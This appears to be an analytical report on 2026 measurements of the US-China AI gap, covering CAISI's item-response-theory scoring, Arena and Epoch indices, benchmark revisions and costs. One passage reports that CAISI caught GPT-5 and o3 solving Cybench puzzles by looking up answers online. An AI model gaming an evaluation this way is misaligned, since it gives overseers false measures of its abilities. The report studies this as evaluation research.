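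Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 tokens of new material, but rereads its notes so often that its total input reaches 20 million tokens. It has used 669,000 weighted tokens (200,000 + 69,000 + 400,000), which is within the PortBench budget but over the SWE-Bench Verified budget.

CAISI also said that it had committed to its suite in advance and had not picked tests according to their results. This commitment matters because a tester who chose among tests after seeing the scores could produce a wide range of lags. In December 2025, CAISI had published a table of eight test scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Five of the nine tests it used for V4 Pro were not in that table, including the three on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by the most. Newer and harder tests made sense because models were running out of room to improve on some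 of the old ones.

### Turning answers into an ability score

CAISI calculated the overall scores with item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. It rises toward 100 percent as ability increases above difficulty and falls toward zero as ability drops below it. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer estimates them all together by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. Models that took different tests can then share one scale, provided enough other models took overlapping sets of tests.

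In this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. The stronger model therefore has the same advantage in odds on every task.

CAISI reports models' abilities on a scale similar to chess ratings, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the gap is uncertain by about 40 points either way, and GPT-5.5's odds are about 10 to 16 times V4 Pro's.

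CAISI then looked for when American models had reached V4 Pro's score, and put the date around the release of GPT-5. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored 999, so American scores rose by about 33 points a month in that period. At that pace, the margin of 28 points equals less than a month of progress, and an error of 100 points in V4 Pro's score would change the lag by about three months. GPT-5.5 then added 261 points in roughly two months. Converting the 460-point gap into time at this faster pace would give a lag much shorter than eight months.

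### Why easy tests hide a gap

A constant ratio of odds produces very different gaps in percentage points, depending on how hard the task is.

| Chance that GPT-5.5 succeeds | Predicted chance for V4 Pro | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |
| 80% | 24% | 56 |
| 90% | 42% | 48 |
| 99% | 89% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 1 |

A test on which GPT-5.5 scores 99.9 percent would make the two models look almost equal. A test that is far too hard would also hide the gap, because both would score near zero. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that high scores hid a gap in tests of whether models behave safely. Two models that scored 0.957 and 0.999 out of 1 differed by nearly five standard units in estimated ability.

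On eight of the nine tests, the gap is narrower than the formula predicts. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on PortBench, from which the formula predicts about 22 percent for V4 Pro, but V4 Pro scored 44. One reason is that a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, both models solve 30 and neither can solve 20. On each of the other 50, GPT-5.5 has a 90 percent chance of success and V4 Pro a 42 percent chance. GPT-5.5 would solve about 75 tasks and V4 Pro about 51. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task would then be about 12.5 times V4 Pro's on the 50 tasks that separate the models, but only about three times V4 Pro's over the whole test.

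The easy tests also explain most of the disagreement with DeepSeek. Without CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and with the remaining fields weighted equally, V4 Pro averages 84 percent, Opus 4.6 85 percent and GPT-5.5 89 percent. That is close to DeepSeek's own claim of a lag of about two months. But all three models score well on the remaining tests, so those tests could not have shown much of a gap even if there was one.

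### Tests that outsiders cannot rerun

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large difference in overall scores to those same three tests and object to each. PortBench is private. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged the scores across tasks, which the public leaderboard does not do. CAISI also ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest.

CAISI's chart groups the three tests together because DeepSeek's report did not feature them, not because all three are secret. CAISI names only two held-out tests, PortBench and the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen. It later described the cyber test as public.

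V4 Pro's 32 percent on that test is uncertain for a different reason. CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks, then used IRT to estimate its ability and predict its results on the rest. This works if the tasks that are harder for other models are also harder for V4 Pro. Imputing this score need not distort the model's overall score, since an IRT fit can leave out tasks that a model never attempted, but an estimate based on fewer tasks is less certain.

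The private tests show that DeepSeek's V4 Pro is weaker than its public scores suggest, but they do not show that DeepSeek trained it on the public tests' answers. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and fell 16 points behind it on PortBench, which is private. Contamination could explain that gap, since private tests prevent it. But OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on the private one, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74 and 44. Unless both models had seen the public answers, the simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from weaker ones.

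Sampling error cannot explain the PortBench gap either. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are 34 points apart, and CAISI later published margins of error of about 5 points for V4 Pro and 3 for GPT-5.5. A large gap in cyber skills also appears on a public test, not just on private ones. In the December table, GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent of Cybench, an older public set of hacking puzzles, and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 percent.

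Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI did not test the models at their best. It ran every agent in the same simple loop, which gives the model tools and a fixed budget. Programmers usually run models in more elaborate software, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and developers train their models to work in it. Their example of what the simple setup misses is Bun, a large software project that had been moved from one programming language to another, with a million lines changed, while tests like CAISI's suggested that models could not yet do such work.

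Using the same setup for every model keeps the test from becoming a comparison of software tools. If the setup lowered all models' scores equally, the ranking would stay the same. Whether it lowers Chinese models' scores more is an open question. Brand and Lambert also disagree about the true gap between open models and the best closed ones, which Brand thinks is smaller than Lambert does.

### The tester's national interest

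CAISI is a US government agency, and the US is one of the two competitors. The news site The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, wrote that the agency "likely has its own political agenda". Its parent department also writes the rules on exporting AI chips, and a large American lead would suggest that those rules are working. But a narrow lead would make CAISI's own work seem urgent, so the agency might gain from either result, unlike the Air Force during the missile gap.

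Some of CAISI's publications read like advocacy. When it first tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it titled the announcement *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and reported that the models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. In its December report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI noted that the model had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 in its first month, although downloads don't measure capability.

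But a biased tester would have had trouble faking most of the V4 Pro results, because the model is open-weight and outsiders can rerun the public tests. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. It has also published findings that embarrass American companies. In a review of agents that cheated on tests, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench puzzle by looking up the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did the same. It found no such cases among the DeepSeek models it checked.

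The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides a partial check on CAISI's results. It tested V4 Pro separately on its own cyber tasks, as it describes in its account of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It had earlier estimated that gap at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Britain is a close American ally, so its tests are weaker evidence than a neutral country's would be, but UK AISI did not have to use CAISI's test suite.

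National interest could influence which skills a government tests more than it influences the scores. A government worried about cyberattacks has good reason to give hacking a fifth of the weight, but a company choosing a model to build websites or summarize documents does not. The lag in the skills that company needs might be longer or shorter.

### One number for uneven skills

CAISI used the simplest version of IRT, which gives each model a single ability score and assumes every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. If two models attempt the same equally weighted tasks, their scores depend only on how many they solve. Suppose one model solves 90 of 100 mathematics tasks and 30 of 100 cyber tasks, and another solves 60 of each. Both get the same ability score, although the second solves twice as many cyber tasks.

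Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how uneven a real model can be. It ranked first on a test in which people judge the code for web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it solved only about 39 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. Expressing its lag as a single number of months would average its lead on one task with a large deficit on another.

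Statisticians have a broader concern about the method. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that psychologists built item response theory for exams taken by many people, whereas AI tests usually have few models and many questions. The models' abilities may also be clustered, as when several come from the same family. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites simulations in which samples like these made rankings unstable. CAISI had 35 models, a small number by the standards of an exam. Its published margins of error don't account for this problem, because they assume that a single ability explains each model's results.

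Costa nevertheless credits CAISI with combining an overall score, fixed token budgets, held-out tasks and cost measurements in one design. CAISI says it chose the simple version partly because it predicts results well. A single score is also a reasonable way to follow general progress if readers can see the results behind it, and CAISI publishes its scores for each test. For readers who need to know about one skill, the scores for that skill are more useful.

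### A cost comparison with one American model

CAISI also compared prices. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison because CAISI had excluded any that did significantly worse on public tests or charged significantly more per token.

CAISI's choice of GPT-5.4 mini for the price comparison was defensible, although one model cannot represent a whole industry's prices. GPT-5.4 mini's overall score of 749 was within the margin of error of V4 Pro's 800, so the two had roughly the same ability. Including the models that CAISI removed for their high prices would mostly have made DeepSeek look even cheaper, though an expensive model can sometimes save money by using fewer tokens. The remaining weakness is that the comparison covered only tasks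 that both models solved. It also left out PortBench, because its partial credit did not fit CAISI's cost method, and ARC-AGI-2, because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems.

The result varied so much between tests partly because the two companies price tokens differently. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and OpenAI charged $0.75. For input the system had already stored, DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 7.5 cents. For output, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million and OpenAI $4.50. At these prices, an agent that reads 100,000 new tokens, writes 20,000 and rereads a million stored ones costs about 26 cents to run on V4 Pro and 24 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. If the agent rereads 3 million stored tokens instead, it costs about 29 cents on V4 Pro and 39 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. Long tasks with a lot of rereading are therefore cheaper on V4 Pro, provided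 both models use the same number of tokens.

In September 2025, CAISI listed cost among DeepSeek's shortcomings. Seven months later it found that V4 Pro was usually cheaper, which is some evidence that CAISI reports results the US government might not welcome.

### GLM-5.2: a shorter lag on different tests

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed it roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. In cyber skills GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the lag there was about four months. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

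CAISI had changed the tests, so the fall from eight months to six does not necessarily show that Chinese models were catching up. The new table omitted ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and added ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. PortBench was the only private test of capability left. CAISI also fitted a separate score for cyber skills, which partly addresses the objection to a single number.

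The eight tests that CAISI used for both Chinese models show only a small difference between them.

| Field | Tests in common | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 39% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench | 59% | 59% |
| Science | FrontierScience, GPQA-Diamond | 82% | 83% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME, PUMaC, SMT | 96% | 97% |

With each field weighted equally, GLM-5.2 leads V4 Pro by about two percentage points. Most of that lead comes from the cyber test, for which CAISI had partly imputed V4 Pro's score. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than V4 Pro. Yet CAISI judged V4 Pro comparable to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, which came out about four months after GPT-5. Part of that four-month difference probably comes from the change of tests, and the two lags alone do not show that China gained ground between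 April and June.

The rest of the method stayed much the same, with the same version of IRT, the same simple agent loop, and the same token budgets for the tests CAISI had kept. CAISI now described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase in the odds. Its earlier description, a tripling every 200 points, gives a ninefold increase over 400, so it was presumably rounded. By the newer description, GPT-5.5's odds in the V4 Pro comparison would be about 14 times V4 Pro's, instead of 12.5 times. Where GPT-5.5 has a 50 percent chance, V4 Pro's would still be about 7 percent.

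Two choices in the setup affected the comparison in opposite directions. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, because GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It also tested the leading American models with their outer safety filters turned off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do. Turning the filters off is the right way to measure what American laboratories have built, but it overstates the help an ordinary user could get from those models with a cyberattack, because the public cannot use them without the filters.

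### Kimi K3: cyber skills only

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. A week later CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on August 12. The report covers only cyber skills and doesn't include an overall score or an estimate of the model's lag in months.

On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web page code, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the report did not name these models. The most serious result in the test is an attack that lets the intruder run any code on the target. The American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi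 K3 on none. If the 41 flaws are like a random sample, a model with a true success rate of 7 percent would have about a one in twenty chance of scoring zero.

The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models had finished it in six or seven out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so finishing the attack shows only that a model can break into a small, weakly protected system once it has a foothold.

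Kimi K3 appears on the same kind of cyber chart as GLM-5.2, but its position is much less certain. The institutes estimated its cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, rather than the wider range of tests used for the other models, so they gave the estimate a larger margin of error. They said the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

Comparisons with the July report on GLM-5.2 also need care. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in that report, with a margin of 0.9, about three points below its score in the Kimi K3 assessment. The model was the same, so the setup or scoring probably changed. The highest score in the July report was 57.2 percent, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the American average of 76.2 must come from stronger models or different conditions. Without the models' names, outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase is progress.

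## Why published estimates of the US-China gap disagree, 2026

In April 2026 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models had "effectively closed". In June David Sacks said the United States was six to nine months ahead. Much of the disagreement was about units, because HAI compared the models' performance and Sacks gave the lead in months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) presented the two claims as a dispute about how fast China was catching up.

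Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the American lead at 2.7 percent. In October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months, and in late November Tom's Hardware reported an 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Source | Date of the scores | Models compared | Scale | What it measures | American lead |
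|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Arena rating, with an arbitrary zero | Which answers people prefer | 1,503 to 1,464, or "2.7%" |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | September 2026 | Anthropic's best model and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 to 100 | Performance on LiveBench's questions and puzzles | 83.4 to 81.1, or "3%" |
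| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | The best American and Chinese models on each day | Months, read from the ECI | General ability, estimated from many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Late November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 to 100 | A weighted average of several tests | 65 to 47 |

All four estimates put an American model first. They use different models, dates and scales, and the choice of scale alone can change the result a great deal. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (March 2026) measured the gap in three ways and got results from 1.4 to 6.8 percent.

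### A percentage of an arbitrary number

Stanford HAI took its scores from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings that work like Elo ratings in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, the chance that a voter prefers its answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 39-point lead therefore means that voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

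The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two models would score 503 and 464, and the 39-point lead would be 8.4 percent. If it added 1,000, the lead would be 1.6 percent. The higher-rated model's expected share of votes would be 56 percent in every case. Calling the lead 2.7 percent is like calling a 20°C day twice as hot as a 10°C day, when the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

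The same point gap can produce different percentages, depending on which model's rating it is divided by. Stanford HAI reports the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another. Dividing 49 by the higher rating gives 3.3 percent, and dividing it by the lower gives 3.4 percent.

The percentage was still widely reported. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in *Fortune*, repeated it along with Stanford's summary that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

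The gap in ratings has narrowed since 2023. In May of that year, the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points, so voters would have preferred the American model at least 85 percent of the time. The gap was smallest in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 5 points, and it had widened to almost 40 points by March 2026.

A model that wins 56 percent of votes can also be much more capable than its rival, because people ask many questions that both models answer well. Suppose voters are evenly split on 80 percent of questions but prefer the American model four times out of five on the harder 20 percent. The American model would win 56 percent of all votes (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8), but its lead on the harder questions alone would be about 240 points.

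The top American rating in Stanford's figures rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is about five months of progress. That is slightly below Epoch AI's average, so the two sources that seemed furthest apart roughly agree, even though Stanford reported near parity and Epoch AI a lag of many months.

### Three percent behind, or 45 percent

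LiveBench, the benchmark behind Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, has a true zero, so percentage differences between its scores are meaningful. But scores can't exceed 100, and they bunch together near that limit, as they did on CAISI's easier tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model therefore earned about 3 percent fewer points than Anthropic's, but lost about 14 percent more.

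A harder set of tests gave a very different result within weeks. On October 28 Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Bloomberg Intelligence's method would put DeepSeek's model 45 percent behind.

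Bloomberg Intelligence also reported that the gap had been 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May. Part of that fall may be real, since V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world on LiveBench. But the percentage would also have fallen if both countries' models had improved equally and were nearing the maximum score. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese, which suggests a wider gap than 3 percent does.

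### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that took different tests, including old models that nobody will test again. Like CAISI's overall score, it uses item response theory, but it works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by a pseudonymous analyst, explains that each benchmark also has a slope *s*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. For a model with capability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D*, the predicted score is

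1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 73 percent, and a model with an ECI of 142 should score 35 percent. On an older benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, both would score about 99 percent. Most of the information about the gap between them therefore comes from the newer benchmark, which is how the ECI avoids most of the ceiling problem.

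Epoch set the ECI scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Those numbers are as arbitrary as Arena's, so expressing the gap as a percentage of an ECI score is also meaningless. Epoch reports the gap in points or months.

To find the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score up to that day and looks for the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. It averages the lags over every day since 2023. The longest lag was 14 months and ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

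Because models are released at intervals, a small change in a score can move the lag by months. In Epoch's table from December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. Because V3.2 trailed o3 by more than a point, its lag was measured from o3's release in April 2025, about seven and a half months before V3.2 came out.

By the following May, Epoch had used more test results to revise its scores for V3.2 to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3, though neither model had changed. V3.2 was now within a point of both o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the first American model clearly ahead of it was GPT-5, from August 2025. By the same rule, V3.2's lag at release was less than four months. Epoch's margin of error for V3.2 in December spanned more than six points, so revisions of this size are to be expected. A lag estimated for a single model is therefore much less reliable than an average over years.

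### Four months or six

In 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this was close to an updated estimate of the US-China lag.

The two figures seem inconsistent. Epoch has elsewhere estimated that the frontier gains 14 to 15 ECI points a year, and at that pace 8 points take 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch also compared the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

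Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the ECI each time, a method called bootstrapping. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, even if it came out behind in the rest. Epoch says that if it had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

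For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. The table gives its lag on that day for each way of deciding which American models count as level with it.

| Newest American model counted as level | Its ECI | Next American model to move ahead | Kimi K2.6's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 4.3 months |
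| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.4 months |

The first row uses the strict rule. The last row accepts a deficit of 2.6 points, which cuts the lag in half. At 14 to 15 points a year, two months of progress is about 2.4 points, so on average Epoch's 5 percent rule had about the same effect as adding 2.4 points to every open model's score.

The strict figure and the simple division still differ by about half a month. The two methods would not agree exactly even with perfect scores, because the frontier advances in steps and 14 to 15 points is an average over a longer period than the five months Epoch studied.

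The 5 percent rule is sensibly meant to avoid calling two models different when the evidence cannot separate them. But it treats the follower as having caught up whenever there is doubt, and a model with fewer test results has a less certain score, so it more easily counts as having caught up. Six months is the better estimate of how far behind the open models probably were.

The 5 percent rule also makes Epoch's own figures hard to compare. Under the rule, Epoch found that open models lagged by three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and by four months in early 2026, so the gap grew slightly. Epoch also published an average lag of seven months for China since 2023. Readers who compared that average with the four-month figure could conclude that China had nearly halved its lag. The three-month and seven-month estimates cover almost the same period, but they differ partly because of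 the rule and partly because the best open models in the early years included American ones, such as Meta's Llama.

Tom's Hardware cites a later Epoch report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That lag is close to both the long-run average and the strict figure for early 2026, so there is little sign that it changed much during the year.

### When the index changes

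Developers retire benchmarks as models master them, and scores from before and after a change are not comparable. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its index with harder ones. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50.

The October revision was larger. For the first time, tests with private questions or hidden answers made up 60 percent of the weight. One new coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, uses 132 tasks from real open-source projects and measures whether the project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, while older tests only checked whether the code ran. In August, GLM-5.3 had scored 60 on the index, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It scored 32 on the October version.

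IT之家 reports that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 with the revision, and attributes this to the move to private questions and harder practical tasks. Those changes probably explain much of the increase, but the leading models had changed too. The 12-point figure also counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best model whose weights anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

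A month later the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points. The leading score had risen by seven points and Kimi's by one, presumably on the same version of the index. The measured gap therefore grew from 3 points in August to 18 in November, but a reader could attribute only the last six points of that increase to new models with any confidence. An analyst would have to score the same two models on both versions to measure the effect of the revision.

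*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) argues that no single set of tests can track the gap over several years, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". People design a benchmark to distinguish between the models available at the time, developers improve their scores until it no longer does, and people switch to new benchmarks. The standard tests in 2023 included word problems and small programming exercises that any current model can do.

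They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and use different tests for each. In their account, the gap repeatedly widens when a leading laboratory makes a discovery, then narrows as the others work out how it was done. They found that in each new era, open models matched the era's first closed model in half the time this had taken in the previous era.

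This describes one moment in each cycle, when the followers match the pioneer's first model. By then the pioneer may have released a much better one. Three eras also give only two halvings, and both could depend on the choice of tests, which Cloutier and colleagues say reflected personal taste as well as popularity. Their finding covers open models from any country, starting with Meta's Llama 2. Still, it is a good reason not to infer a long-term trend from one benchmark.

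Artificial Analysis keeps revising its main index to compare current models. In October it added a separate "Progress Index", modeled on the ECI, to place models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale.

### What the tests count

Chinese developers have done best in coding and agent tasks, so an index that gives these more weight shows a smaller gap. In July 2026, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01. On that index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier when it came out. On the ECI, scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

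The second estimate is less precise than it looks. Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated one from early results, with a range of 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with Epoch's May scores for American models, that range alone would put the lag at about three to seven months. One of the early results supports the longer lag. Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

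Kimi K3 looked better in Moonshot's own announcement, where it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks reported. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and by scaling01's count none tested long documents, cyber skills or serious mathematics.

The ECI still depends on which benchmarks someone chooses to include. It estimates how informative each benchmark is instead of using hand-picked weights, but a collection full of coding tests would mostly measure coding.

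The gap between two models also depends on how tests are weighted within a single version of an index. In the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents, with 67 percent. On HLE-Diamond it scored 37 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent. The two models could look almost level or very far apart, depending on which test received more weight.

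### Training for the test and grading one's own

Contamination can raise a public benchmark score without making a model much more useful, but a more common way to do this is to buy or write training material that resembles the test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls this the industry standard at many laboratories, which buy data for the benchmarks where they are behind, but says the published scores are still genuine.

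If all developers do this equally, it inflates every score but doesn't change the gap. Open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, so Epoch AI thinks their developers do it more and concludes that its estimate may understate the true gap. The gap widened on Artificial Analysis's October index, which is consistent with that, although the new tests were also harder.

Developers also report their own results. SPAR Research compared 194 self-reported scores with independent results for the same model on the same benchmark, and the developers' figures were 5.0 percentage points higher on average. That is more than twice the LiveBench gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported. An analyst who compares a Chinese company's own score with an independent score for an American model could therefore miss a real American lead of five points.

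SPAR Research found no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese developers in this respect. This is fair evidence against the idea that Chinese companies are unusually dishonest about their scores, but it does not conflict with Epoch's concern. A model trained to do well on a public test will do well whoever runs it, so comparing developers' results with outsiders' cannot detect such training. The evidence is also thin, because SPAR Research tracked 447 models and 291 benchmarks but could check fewer than 0.2 percent of the about 130,000 possible pairs.

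### Cost, effort and release dates

A single score per model also doesn't show how much computing the model used. Developers now let users choose how long a model thinks. On the October index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher at its highest setting than at its lowest, and the average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. At the lowest setting it would have scored about 35, below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46.

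Chinese models look much stronger when comparisons include cost. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. The cost difference can be far larger in a particular field. On a set of business strategy tasks in July, Claude Fable 5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 12 points but cost more than 100 times as much per task ($3.48 against $0.03), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*.

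A company and a government can reasonably disagree about who is ahead, even when they read the same results. The cheaper model may be the better choice for a company. The highest score matters more to a government worried about what a rival could do in an emergency, because a state would pay $10 for a task that was important enough.

Estimates also depend on when they are made. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. It fell because American companies had released new models in the meantime. A comparison made just after a Chinese release will usually show a smaller gap than one made just after an American release. Epoch mostly avoids this problem by averaging over every day.

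Epoch includes only models with enough public test results and dates them from their release. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models, China's true lag is longer than the published one. Averaging cannot correct for models that American companies hold back, such as Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

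## Claude Mythos Preview and the lead of a single developer, 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use so they could start repairing their programs.

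Anthropic called these skills another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", meaning a lead over other countries. It did not expect its own lead over other developers to last, and wrote that such capabilities would soon spread. While its lead lasted, most people could not test it because they could not run the model.

### What outsiders could check

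Anthropic described three sets of flaws that software maintainers had already fixed. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the written details. Nobody can work out the details from a hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April.

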